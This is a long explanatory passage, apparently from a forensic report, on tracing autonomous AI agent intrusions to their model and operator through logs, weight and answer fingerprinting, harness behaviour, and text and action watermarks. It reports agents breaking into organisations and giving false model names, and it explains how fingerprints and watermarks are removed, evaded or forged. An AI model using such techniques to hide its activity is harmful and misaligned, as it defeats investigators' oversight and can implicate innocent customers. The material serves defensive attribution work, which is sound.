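All three organisations kept logs detailed enough to link an action to a particular run, but they also needed a reason to check them. OpenAI had an alert about something else, Anthropic read about a competitor's incident, and the institute saw strange traffic on its network. An operator without monitoring might never have such a reason, so a victim's report can be very useful. The report should include exact times, account names and any unusual text from the agent's files, so that the operator can search for them. The library's administrator could send these details to the company hosting the model even before knowing which customer was involved.

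The operator must then tell someone. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face link within a day of finding it, but by then Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion and had recognised OpenAI's hostname. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the German wiki episode until outsiders had published their findings. Anthropic disclosed incidents that at least two of the victims had not noticed, which is better evidence of willingness to disclose. We can't tell how many other operators have found something in their logs and kept quiet, or have chosen not to look, because such cases become public only if somebody else discovers them.

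A criminal who runs an agent for money has strong reason to delete its logs and say nothing, and a hobbyist running an open-weight model at home may never have kept logs. If no operator comes forward, investigators have only the traces the agent left with its victims and with the companies whose services it used. The text it wrote may at least help them identify its model.

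## Identifying the model by its fingerprint

A fingerprint is a feature of a model's weights or answers that distinguishes the model from others. *AdaptPrint* (2026) explains that a fingerprint usually comes from the model's own properties, whereas the developer adds a watermark on purpose. An investigator can read a fingerprint most reliably from weights on a disk, less reliably from a model they can question, and least reliably from text left in a log, which is all the library's administrator has.

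### With the weights on disk

If the machine holds a file of weights, the investigator can compute the file's hash and compare it with the hashes listed on model-sharing sites. A match almost certainly means the file is an exact copy. This would work if an agent installed unmodified copies of Qwen, as Palisade's did in its tests. But changing a single number in the file changes the hash completely, and volunteers publish many compressed versions of popular models, so the absence of a match proves very little.

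*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a comparison that still works after many such changes. It treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and scores two models by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Models that other developers had made by further training LLaMA-7B scored high against it, because such training changes the weights only slightly. Independently trained models scored almost 0, because training starts from random numbers and two random lists of that length are nearly always close to right angles.

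This simple version is easy to defeat, because someone can rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers. For example, two of the matrices in each layer, W_Q and W_K, affect the output only through their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiply the first by any invertible matrix C and the second by its inverse, and the product stays the same:

(W_Q C)(C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Zeng and colleagues therefore compare products of this kind, in which the rearrangement cancels out.

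*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the models' internal activity instead of their weights. It gives both models the same 200 texts and records the activity in one middle layer. For each model, it makes a table of how similar the activity is for every pair of texts, then scores how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. The order and number of the model's internal units don't matter, because the tables contain only similarities between texts. Llemma, a descendant of Llama-2, had been trained on another 700 billion tokens. REEF still scored it at 0.996 against its parent, while HuRef's product-based score had dropped to 0.23.

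REEF's early results have not held up well. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested REEF and HuRef on 56 models from seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, REEF classified every unrelated pair as related. HuRef's product-based score identified 93.9% of the related pairs and made no false matches.

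Tang and colleagues found two causes. The first is that a layer has thousands of internal dimensions, which biases REEF's score upwards when only 200 texts are used. Even two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, which a standard correction reduced to 0.001. The second is probably that models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways, because unrelated models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other after the correction. Related models scored higher on average (0.80, compared with 0.65 for unrelated models), but the ranges overlap. One Qwen3 model scored slightly higher against an unrelated Qwen2.5 model than against a version of itself trained to follow instructions.

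Tang and colleagues also propose a method that measures how much each layer changes the model's representation of a text. It sorted all 770 pairs correctly, which is encouraging, but the pairs come from only seven families, so they are much weaker evidence than 770 independent tests would be.

A high HuRef score is therefore the best evidence available when no hash matches. A low score doesn't rule out a relationship. Llemma's 0.23 is below the cut-off but far above the 0.003 average for unrelated pairs in the 2026 retest, so a score like that would be a good reason to look further. Both methods need the candidate model's weights as well as the suspect model's, so if the file on the disk is a stolen copy of a private model, only that model's developer can make the comparison.

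### With a model that answers questions

Sometimes the weights are out of reach but the model will answer, for instance because the harness uses a server whose owner is willing to help. Asking the model for its name is not enough. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that Alibaba's Qwen2-7B attributed itself to DeepMind and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini thought it was GPT-4. LLMmap identifies models from a wider set of answers:

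1. It sends eight fixed questions, such as who created the model, a request the model should refuse, and a sentence that mixes languages.
2. A separate language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers.
3. A small neural network combines the eight lists into one fingerprint.
4. LLMmap names the known model whose stored fingerprint is closest.

A model's wrong answers about who made it are useful because a given model tends to make the same mistake each time. In tests on 42 models, a version trained to choose among only those models was right 95% of the time, or 90% with three questions. The version described above was right 91% of the time, and 81% for models that the neural network had not seen in training. Investigators would normally be dealing with such unseen models, since they can add a new model's fingerprint to the database much faster than they can retrain the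 network.

Those 42 models date from 2024 or earlier. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) retested LLMmap on modified versions of other models, and LLMmap did much worse. It ranked the original model first in 5 of 22 cases and in the top three in 11. LLMmap was built to recognise particular models rather than modified versions of them, which investigators will often encounter.

A newer method needs only single-token answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes repeatedly asking short questions of 165 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter and comparing how often each model gave each answer. If the cut-off is set so that false matches and missed matches are equally common, both rates are 7.3%. That is decent for checking one suspected model, but an investigator who tested all 165 would get about 12 false matches along with the right one. The tests also found a service sold under a company's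 own brand whose answers were indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model, so even the name on an invoice may not identify the underlying model.

An investigator who suspects a particular model and has a trusted copy can use the two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The investigator sends both models the same prompts many times, then counts how many characters differ between answers from different models and between answers from the same model. If the two models are the same, the two counts should be about equal. To find out whether a gap between the counts could be chance, the investigator randomly reassigns the answers between the two models many times and recalculates the gap each time. If the real gap is bigger than 95% of the recalculated ones, the investigator concludes that the models differ. If they are actually the same, this should happen only 5% of the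 time.

That 5% is too optimistic in practice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that two copies of one model can give noticeably different answers because their hosts use different software. When a service had replaced a small model with a compressed version of itself, the test detected the swap less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, which is no better than chance. A result of "no difference" is therefore weak evidence that two models are the same.

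*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model descends from another. The tester gives the unknown model and a possible parent thousands of short prompts with no obvious continuation, and records how often the two choose the same next token. The tester then compares the unknown model in the same way with control models, which are known not to be its ancestors. The tester concludes that the unknown model descends from the possible parent only if the two agree significantly more often than the unknown model agrees with any control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

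In a made-up example, the unknown model agrees with the candidate on 41% of prompts and with the best control on 35%. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five with 100 prompts, but less than once in a million times with 3,000.

In two collections totaling more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90% of the true relationships with 3,000 prompts per model, and 5 to 10% of the relationships it reported were false. With more prompts, it found more relationships, but a larger share of those it reported were false because it began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With four controls picked at random from the more varied collection, over 90% of the reported relationships were false. A coding model needs other coding models as controls, because otherwise the ordinary resemblance between coding models looks like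 descent. All the models had at most 4 billion weights, which is small for an agent.

Accuracy figures from a method's own developers generally deserve some suspicion. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test that identifies a model's family by how many tokens the model counts in a prompt. The test was perfect during development. It could give a reading for only half of the cases held back until the end, and among those it identified only half of the related pairs.

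### With only the text it left behind

If only a log remains, an investigator has to identify the model from what it wrote. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues cite a classifier by Sun and colleagues that told apart models from five vendors with 97% accuracy, using only their answers. They also cite Trace, which identified the model's family from an intruder's commands in 98% of sessions. But Trace chose among only seven models, each from a different family and all attempting the same hacking exercise.

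Their own test is closer to what an investigator would face. It involved 15 models, several harnesses and seven kinds of task. They got their text from the change records that their decoys demanded. The method is quite simple:

1. Split each piece of the agent's prose into overlapping runs of two to five characters.
2. Count the runs, and give more weight to those that few texts contain.
3. Average the counts over everything the agent wrote in the session.
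4. Compare the result with a stored average for each known model, and pick the closest.

The classifier picked the right model in 54% of sessions on one decoy and 45% on another, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The right model was among its top three choices in 78% and 67% of sessions, respectively. When the agents had a kind of task that the classifier had not seen, accuracy on the weaker decoy fell to 36%. Accuracy also differed widely between models, at 81% for Grok-4.6 but only 21% for GLM-5.3, perhaps because its close relative GLM-5.3-Flash was also a candidate.

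The study's headline accuracy of about 90% comes mostly from a separate method, a form on the decoys that required the name of the agent's model. Agents often filled it in truthfully, but they also gave many false names, usually those of retired models. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models claimed at least once to be a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pasquini and colleagues therefore ignore a list of common false answers and take the first plausible name that remains, which was right in 89% of sessions. An old Claude or GPT name in a 2026 log is very weak evidence of which model the agent was using.

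The English remarks in the library's log could serve as a writing sample. A response firm could run the same harness with each plausible model on similar work and compare their remarks with those in the log. It should expect a shortlist of perhaps three models.

### Secret questions planted by the developer

Some developers plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it, by training it to give a fixed answer to a secret question and otherwise behave normally. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes the best-known method, Instructional Fingerprinting, this way. In an example from *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), the question is a request to decrypt a jumble of characters from several alphabets, and the model answers with the Japanese word for hedgehog. An unrelated model is unlikely to give that answer, so a correct answer is very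 strong evidence of the model's origin. A method called Chain & Hash uses cryptography to choose the answers, which makes it harder for a developer to find an answer the model already happens to give and claim to have planted it.

A wrong answer proves much less than a right one. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can remove a planted fingerprint, and that developers can't add one to a model whose weights they have already published.

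Planted questions also tend to look odd. *ImF* (2025) points out that the question and answer have little to do with each other, unlike in a model's normal behaviour. Someone running a copied model could therefore block strange questions before they reach it. *ImF* proposes a less conspicuous fingerprint, and *FPEdit* (2025) proposes one that changes only a small part of the weights.

The administrator can't use any of this alone, because only the developer knows the question. If the administrator can send questions to the unknown model, the developer could supply one. But whoever runs the model may then see it in their logs, and the developer might have to stop using that question.

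### What breaks identification in practice

The most common complication is the harness's instructions, which tell the model how to write and what to call itself. The harness may also change the model's answers before anyone else sees them. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) warns that a fingerprint made by questioning a model directly may not work through a harness, and identifies the model inside a coding agent by how the agent carries out test tasks. *AgentTrace* (2026) uses small copying errors, such as stray spaces, which arise because models split text into tokens differently. Both methods require giving the agent tasks, which the victim of an unknown agent usually can't do. If the harness leads the investigator to a model server, they may be able to question the model there without the harness's instructions.

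Further training can make a model harder to identify. HuRef still works after ordinary amounts of it, but in REEF's tests it worked less well once a derived model had been trained on about 13 billion more tokens. LLMmap made the most errors on Llama-3-70B, which it confused with a version that another company had trained further. LLMmap also relies partly on how models refuse harmful requests. The Taiwanese operator in Acronis' BOSSAI case ran models with their refusals removed, and such models would probably give LLMmap misleading responses to those requests.

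Merging combines several models into one, so the correct identification may be a list of parent models. When developers averaged the weights of three related models, all three parents scored high on both HuRef and REEF. When they trained one model to imitate the outputs of several, HuRef's product-based scores against the parents were all 0.25 or lower. Zhang and colleagues counted REEF's scores of 0.67 and 0.62 for two of those parents as successes, but unrelated pairs averaged 0.73 in the 2026 retest, so these scores are not evidence of descent.

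Compression usually changes a model's hash. Removing whole parts of the model also changes the shape of its matrices, which makes HuRef's simple comparison fail completely. HuRef's product-based version gave compressed descendants of Llama-2 scores between 0.35 and 0.61, some above the cut-off and some below it.

One agent may also use several models. The harness that Sysdig watched in June requested several models, and some harnesses have a second model summarise long outputs for the first. A classifier that averages all the text in a session could match none of the models used, or match one that the agent never used. It is safer to classify each stretch of the log separately and see whether the results agree.

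Fingerprinting is least reliable when the model isn't in the reference set, as with the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A classifier that always picks the closest known model would have named the wrong one every time. LLMmap has an optional step that checks whether a model is missing from its reference set, but this check is right only about 82% of the time. Any report of a match should list the candidate models and the date of the reference set, since developers now release models every few weeks.

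### Removing and faking a fingerprint

Removing a fingerprint from the weights is hard. When Zeng and colleagues tried to train a model so that its weights pointed in a new direction, its performance quickly deteriorated. Zhang and colleagues report that training a model to evade REEF made it unusable. Rearranging the weights doesn't harm performance, however, and HuRef protects against it imperfectly. In REEF's tests, the product-based score stayed above 0.98 for two rearranged models but dropped to 0.19 for a third, Llama-2. Planted fingerprints are easier to remove, and researchers have published methods for erasing them and for suppressing the secret answer.

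Operators can also filter a model's output. *LLMmap* reports that its accuracy fell by more than half when answers that named a developer or refused a request were blocked or replaced, but recovered almost completely with other kinds of question. Even 30 ordinary prompts, such as requests to rewrite a sentence, identified models well. An operator can block a few revealing questions, but blocking everything would make the model useless. However, an investigator who has only a log can't change the questions.

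The easiest way to disguise a model is to give a false name. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to claim to be a different model, 92% did so, and the accuracy of identifying models by their declared names fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. These figures are for six models and one kind of task, so they are not comparable with the 54% above. The agents were not told to imitate another model's style, which would be a much harder test of the classifier.

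Researchers have also studied how to fake a fingerprint. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) examines how a service could make a cheap model pass for an expensive one, and Tang and colleagues cite work showing that some fingerprints let people claim models they didn't make. More simply, an intruder could leave one model's weights on the disk while using another over the network. Before relying on a hash of the weights file, the investigator should check in the memory copy that the suspicious process had loaded that file.

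### Identifying the harness

The harness has its own fingerprint, which investigators should report separately from the model's. In the July intrusion, Hugging Face thought it recognised a harness for security research but guessed wrong about the model. If the harness is on the victim's machine, its files usually identify it. If it runs elsewhere, Pasquini and colleagues show that its technical behaviour can identify it.

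One of these habits is hiding passwords and keys. Some harnesses mask anything that looks like a secret before the model reads it, each by its own rules. The researchers built a decoy whose log leaked three credentials in different formats:

| Credential in the decoy's log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Shown | Masked | Shown | Shown |
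| Access token in two parts | Masked | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Access token in three parts | Masked | Masked | Shown | Shown |

If an agent tries to log in with a shortened token that keeps the first six and last four characters, its harness is probably Hermes Agent. The decoy tells the other harnesses apart by delaying one reply for 150 seconds and recording when the caller gives up, and by checking whether several requests arrive at once or one after another.

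The researchers wrote their rules from the source code of about twenty harnesses before they tested them on four. They named the right harness in 92% of sessions. In 44% of sessions, they had evidence that the model could not have produced itself, and those identifications were all correct. The rest relied on weaker signs. For example, requests that arrive one at a time may mean that the harness runs them in sequence, or that the model asked for one at a time. Half of the failures were sessions too short to give a reading. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test can't fully separate the traits of that harness from those of the model.

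Writing style, by contrast, depends mainly on the model. The classifier's accuracy fell by at most four percentage points on harnesses absent from its training data. An investigator can therefore identify the model from the prose and the harness from the timing and the masked secrets, and an error about one need not cause an error about the other. An ordinary server log may show when requests arrived and when the caller gave up, but the masking test works only if someone set up the decoy before the agent arrived.

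## Reading watermarks in an agent's output

A watermark is a pattern that the developer deliberately adds to a model's text, unlike the accidental writing habits that can also reveal the model. The developer uses a secret key to steer the model's choice of words. Whoever holds the key can test a text for the pattern and estimate how often unmarked text would show it by chance. If the remarks in the library's log carry a watermark, it could identify the developer, and some designs could also identify the customer.

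### The green-list watermark

A language model writes one token at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hide a signal in those choices:

1. Before each new token, the software uses the previous token and a secret rule to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
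3. The software raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount.
4. The model picks a token as usual. It picks green more often where several tokens are about equally likely, but hardly ever changes its choice where only one makes sense.

To test a text, the key holder rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require the model. The score is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

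where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the share expected by chance. The top line is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that count in unmarked text.

Suppose a log contains 200 tokens of an agent's prose, half the vocabulary is green at each position, and 130 of the tokens are green. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Unmarked text would score this high about one time in 90,000.

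In a test on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages scored above 4. The rest were mainly passages where the model had few likely options for the next token, often because it was reproducing memorised text.

Repetition can produce false matches. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes the name fifty times will seem to have used the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each pair of tokens only once. An agent's log repeats the same paths and options, so it may contain far fewer usable tokens than total tokens.

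### A separate key for every customer

If all customers share one key, a match identifies the developer at most. To trace a text to a customer, the developer could give each customer a separate key and test the text against every key. With a million customers and the threshold in the example, about 11 would match by chance. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the chance of at least one false match among M candidates as 1 − (1 − p)^M, where p is the chance of a false match for a single key. With these numbers, the developer would almost certainly find a match even if the text came from none of its customers.

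Testing more text solves this. If 65% of the tokens are still green, using 350 tokens instead of 200 raises z to about 5.6. The probability of getting a score that high by chance is about 1 in 100 million for one key, or about 1 in 100 across the million keys. The developer can also test fewer keys. If connection records leave only 50 possible accounts, the original 200 tokens are enough, with a chance of about 1 in 1,800 that any innocent account matches.

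Other designs encode an account number in the text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain that the number can determine which key or which split of the vocabulary the software uses. Twenty bits are enough to number a million customers. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, show that using one signal both to detect a mark and to identify the user produces more false detections as the number of users grows. They propose a separate mark for each purpose. *Three Bricks* reports a simulation with 100,000 possible users that identified the right user half the time and never identified a wrong one, while flagging only one unmarked text in a million. The texts in the simulation had not been edited.

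These calculations assume that all keys behave alike. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks and found that they differ. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, about a tenth of green-list keys flagged more than 1.5% of unmarked web text, although the average over all keys stayed below 1%. A key that favours common word pairs will match ordinary writing too often. If each customer has a separate key, false matches would therefore fall repeatedly on the same customers, and a customer who matched in two investigations might look like a repeat offender.

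Even a perfect customer mark would only identify an account. In the library's case it would lead to the design studio, because the intruder's requests used the studio's leaked key. If the hosting company still has the conversation, it can find the account by searching for the text, so a customer mark would help mainly after the company has deleted its logs.

### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI mark

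Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024 and compared marked with unmarked text in nearly 20 million live responses. This was the known large deployment at the time. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes the method as a tournament. The software draws many candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities. In each round, it uses a secret key and the last few tokens to assign every candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher number wins, and ties are broken at random. A detector with the keys recalculates these numbers for the tokens in a text. They average about one half in unmarked text and more in marked text.

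Many more companies began watermarking when the EU AI Act's marking rules took effect on 2 August 2026. About 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code that accepts watermarks as one way to comply. Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text. It says in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that text from supported models carries the mark worldwide, including text from its developer service, its coding agent Claude Code and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This covers most of the ways an agent could use Claude, although some older models don't carry the mark reliably under every setting.

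OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, covers much less of what agents write. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex within the EU, but that customers of its developer service have to opt in. An operator planning a break-in is unlikely to do so.

| Marked prose | Length | Share detected | False positives allowed |
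|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, OPT-1.3B | 200 tokens | 98.4% | about 1 in 30,000 |
| textGrain, OpenAI's figures | 200 tokens | about 80% | 1 in 100 |
| SynthID-Text, two open-weight models | 200 tokens | 39% | 1 in 100 |
| SynthID-Text, two open-weight models | 400 tokens | 56–59% | 1 in 100 |

The green list does best partly because it changes the model's probabilities, which somewhat lowers the quality of its text. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text in a setting that leaves the probabilities of any single response unchanged. They ran the public code with a simple detector, so Anthropic's own system may do better or worse.

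At a detection rate of 39%, a positive result on 200 tokens is 39 times as likely for marked text as for unmarked text, which is strong evidence of a watermark. A negative result is about 0.6 times as likely, which is very weak evidence that the text is unmarked. Claude may also have written the text before Anthropic began to mark that model. Desyatirikov sent the same prompts to Claude Sonnet 5 in September and November 2026 and found a pattern consistent with a watermark only in November, after Anthropic had added the model to its list. The investigator therefore needs the date of the log as well as the model's name.

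Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a positive result can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. An agent's log can also test positive because it includes web pages and files that the agent read, some of which Claude may have written for somebody else. The investigator should remove that material before testing the agent's own remarks.

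The library probably couldn't run the test itself. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers. OpenAI is also starting with researchers, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Testing without the key is no substitute for a detector. Desyatirikov's first ten set-ups found no watermark in the output of a model that Anthropic says it marks. A redesigned test found a pattern, but under his own rules the result was inconclusive because the model refused some prompts far more often than others. He also needed thousands of fresh answers from a live model, which nobody can get from a log.

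Anthropic says its watermark carries no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check this, because text marked with one shared key looks the same to them as text marked with a separate key for each customer. An investigator who wants a customer's name will therefore have to ask the provider to check its account records.

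### Why commands and code carry little signal

A watermark requires several acceptable tokens to choose from, and commands offer few such choices. To list the files in a folder, an agent has to write the exact command name and folder path. Changing a token to match the watermark key would break the command.

Suppose the model has a free choice at only 20 of 200 tokens, and always picks green there. The other 180 tokens are green half the time, so the total is about 110 and z is only 1.4. Unmarked text would score that high about 1 time in 13. It would take a log of about 1,800 tokens to reach the z of 4.2 that 200 tokens of prose gave.

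Nemecek and colleagues had two models complete 364 programming tasks and tested how well the detector separated marked from unmarked code. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.55 and 0.57 for the two models, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for prose. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with the watermark on or off. SynthID-Text also leaves a token unmarked when the few tokens before it repeat a sequence from earlier in the response, so repetitive commands add even less evidence of a watermark.

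A watermark detector can also flag code that has no watermark. Dao and colleagues set the threshold of one SynthID-Text detector to flag 1% of unmarked passages of ordinary web text. On unmarked Python code, it flagged more than a third on average. A positive result from such a detector could be at most about three times as likely for marked code as for unmarked code, which is far too little evidence to name a developer. Dao and colleagues suspect, but can't confirm, that Google uses a detector of this kind. Before accepting a match on an agent's scripts, an investigator should ask the provider for the false-positive rate on code.

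Code comments are more promising because they can be worded in many ways. Agents write unusually long comments, so an investigator could extract them from the scripts and test them together with the remarks in the log.

### Marking an agent's choice of actions

Researchers have also tried to watermark an agent's actions. In an example from *AgentMark* (2026), an agent writes a sentence about bookmarking a post with a travel tag. The website records only the bookmark and the tag, so any watermark in the wording is lost. AgentMark instead obtains a list of the agent's possible next actions with a probability for each, then uses a key to choose among them without changing those probabilities. The sequence of choices can encode an identifier.

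Such a mark needs many free choices. If an agent had two equally good options at every step, 20 steps would be just enough to give a million operators different sequences, but a random sequence would then match some operator's about 95% of the time. With 30 steps, the chance of a false match would fall to about one in a thousand. Most real steps aren't free in this way. For example, a login has to come before the command that depends on it.

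An investigator may also have only part of the sequence. An, Park and colleagues (*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, 2026) argue that earlier methods fail on incomplete logs because they need each step's number. Their method, SeqWM, marks the transitions from one action to the next, so a detector can start anywhere in the log. They compare the log's watermark score with the scores that random keys give on the same log, and report reliable detection even when logs are damaged.

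*Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a way to watermark the datasets that developers use to train agents. The method adds extra actions to a dataset, so that a model later trained on it repeats those actions. Finding one of them in a victim's log would suggest which data the model was trained on, but would help very little in identifying the operator.

All of these are research proposals, and they share a practical weakness. AgentMark, for example, works outside the model, without changing its weights or its choice of tokens, so the person who sets up the agent would presumably have to install it. A business might install it to track its own agents, but an intruder wouldn't.

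### Removing and forging a mark

Light editing leaves much of a strong mark in a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 green tokens and an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way. The text still has 600 green tokens, so z is about 6.3. They estimate that an attacker must change roughly a quarter of the tokens to remove the mark from a long text. Weaker marks in shorter texts disappear with less editing. OpenAI reports that detection of its watermark falls from about 80% to 17% after 25% of the words change.

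Rewriting the text with another model weakens the watermark substantially, and translation destroys it. An operator may do this without meaning to hide anything, for example if a second model in the harness summarises the first one's notes. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, accept that no watermark can withstand every attacker who adapts to it. The proof, which Nemecek and colleagues also discuss, assumes an attacker who can generate rewrites and judge their quality. Any operator with a second capable model comes close to meeting that condition. Operators can also wrongly believe that they have removed a watermark. A tool advertised as stripping Claude's watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

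Forgery is a more serious problem for attribution than removal, because it can implicate somebody else. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in 2024 that an attacker could learn enough of a watermark's rules from a model's answers to forge or remove it for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%. They tested research watermarks, mostly of the green-list kind, so the rate doesn't apply to the systems companies use now.

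Marks on actions can also be forged. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that if the same situations and keyed choices recur across sessions, someone who reads enough logs can learn the pattern and produce a false trail that points to the owner. It proposes tying each mark to a single session.

Someone who wants an intrusion to look like the work of a Claude agent often doesn't need to forge a watermark. They can ask Claude for some harmless notes and leave them on the server, and the notes will pass the test because their watermark is real. The investigator should check that the watermarked notes belong to the activity, for instance by confirming that they mention command results before anyone else could have known them.

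### Building the mark into the weights

The watermarks above, except those on actions, depend on software that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them with other software and leave the watermark out. A mark for an open-weight model therefore has to be part of the weights.

*GaussMark* (2025) describes a way to do this by adding small random numbers to some of the weights and keeping those numbers as the key. To test a text, the developer calculates how a slight change in each of those weights would alter the text's probability under the original model, then measures how closely these changes line up with the key. For unmarked text and a randomly drawn key, the score follows the same bell curve as z, so the developer can calculate the chance of a false match. Writing marked text takes no extra time, but *Watermarking Diffusion Language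 Models* (2025) calls detection "prohibitively expensive". Each test needs the model, whereas the green-list test needs only the key and a way to split text into tokens.

The other main approach is to train a model on the output of a watermarked one until it reproduces the pattern by itself. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested both approaches against common modifications, including further training, compression and merging, and found that existing methods were not durable.

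*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that GaussMark caught about 89% of marked English texts at a 1% false-positive rate, but only about 34% after an equal merge with another model. Marks that models had learned by training also collapsed. A 34% detection rate is still far above the false-positive rate, so an investigator with many long texts from one agent might detect the mark by combining them.

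Further training is an even more common threat, since people often adapt open-weight models to their own tasks. *WAPITI* (2024) reports that existing watermarks don't work well with models that have had further training, and that an attacker can use such training to remove them. It proposes copying the watermark's changes from the original model into the adapted one, and reports that the mark then resists removal by training. This helps a company that wants to mark an adapted model it publishes, but not when an operator privately adapts an unmarked model, because the operator would have to add the mark.

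## What the model's identity proves when anyone can download it

Suppose a response firm is confident about which model wrote the remarks in the library's log. The fewer people who could have been running that model, the more this narrows the search for the operator.

### Unreleased, hosted and open models

Almost the only people who can run an unreleased model are its developer's staff and perhaps a few outside testers and early customers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, so recognising the model would have pointed directly to OpenAI, but no outsider could have recognised it.

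This inference fails if the weights have been stolen, because a thief can run a copy anywhere. The developer can check by searching the logs of its own runs for the agent's commands. If they appear, the agent was running on the developer's systems. If they don't, someone may have stolen the weights, or the logs may have gaps. Restricted models have leaked before. In January 2024 an anonymous account posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and the chief executive of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. If an investigator had found an agent running Miqu the following month, its operator would probably have been someone other than Mistral.

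If a company hosts the model, its records can identify the agent's operator, or at least the account the agent uses. In the library's case, that account belongs to the design studio whose key someone took. Several cloud providers may sell access to the same model, so the administrator may have to ask more than one.

With open weights, the operator can run the model on a private machine, leaving no customer record. But many people who use open models pay somebody else to run them. The operator whom Unit 42 placed in Zhuhai reached DeepSeek's model through DeepSeek's own service. An investigator should check whether the agent's network connections lead to a hosting company before concluding that nobody has an account record.

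An agent's skill is a poor guide to whether its model is open. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 69% of tasks, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70% and the best model solved 74%. These figures come from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey. The gap is much wider in scientific work, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on one test and most open models scored below 10%. An agent that does very hard science therefore probably uses a closed model, but this clue won't last. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models become able to handle tasks of a given length about four months after closed ones do.

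### The arithmetic of a shared model

An investigator who has identified the agent's model can update the odds that a suspect is the operator by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that the agent would use that model if the suspect were the operator, divided by the probability that it would if someone else were.

Suppose that, based on other evidence, the odds that a suspect operates the agent are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. The agent runs on an open model that this suspect would use with probability 0.6 and that comparable actors would use with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 99, or about 3%. Even if the suspect used only this model, the ratio would be 1 / 0.2 = 5, and the probability would still be under 5%.

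A version that somebody has trained further and kept private is much better evidence. If finding it is 1,000 times as likely when this suspect runs the agent as when someone else does, the same starting odds of 1 to 99 become 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%.

| What the agent runs on | Probability if the suspect is the operator | Probability if someone else is | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion rises from 1% to |
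|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open model that everyone favours | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1% (no change) |
| An open model that the suspect favours | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 3% |
| The suspect's private version | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 91% |
| The same version, which may have leaked | 0.5 | 0.0105 | 48 | 32% |

The last row adds a 1% chance that, if someone else is responsible, they used a leaked copy. This removes most of the suspicion, so an investigator who relies on a model being private has to check how private it was.

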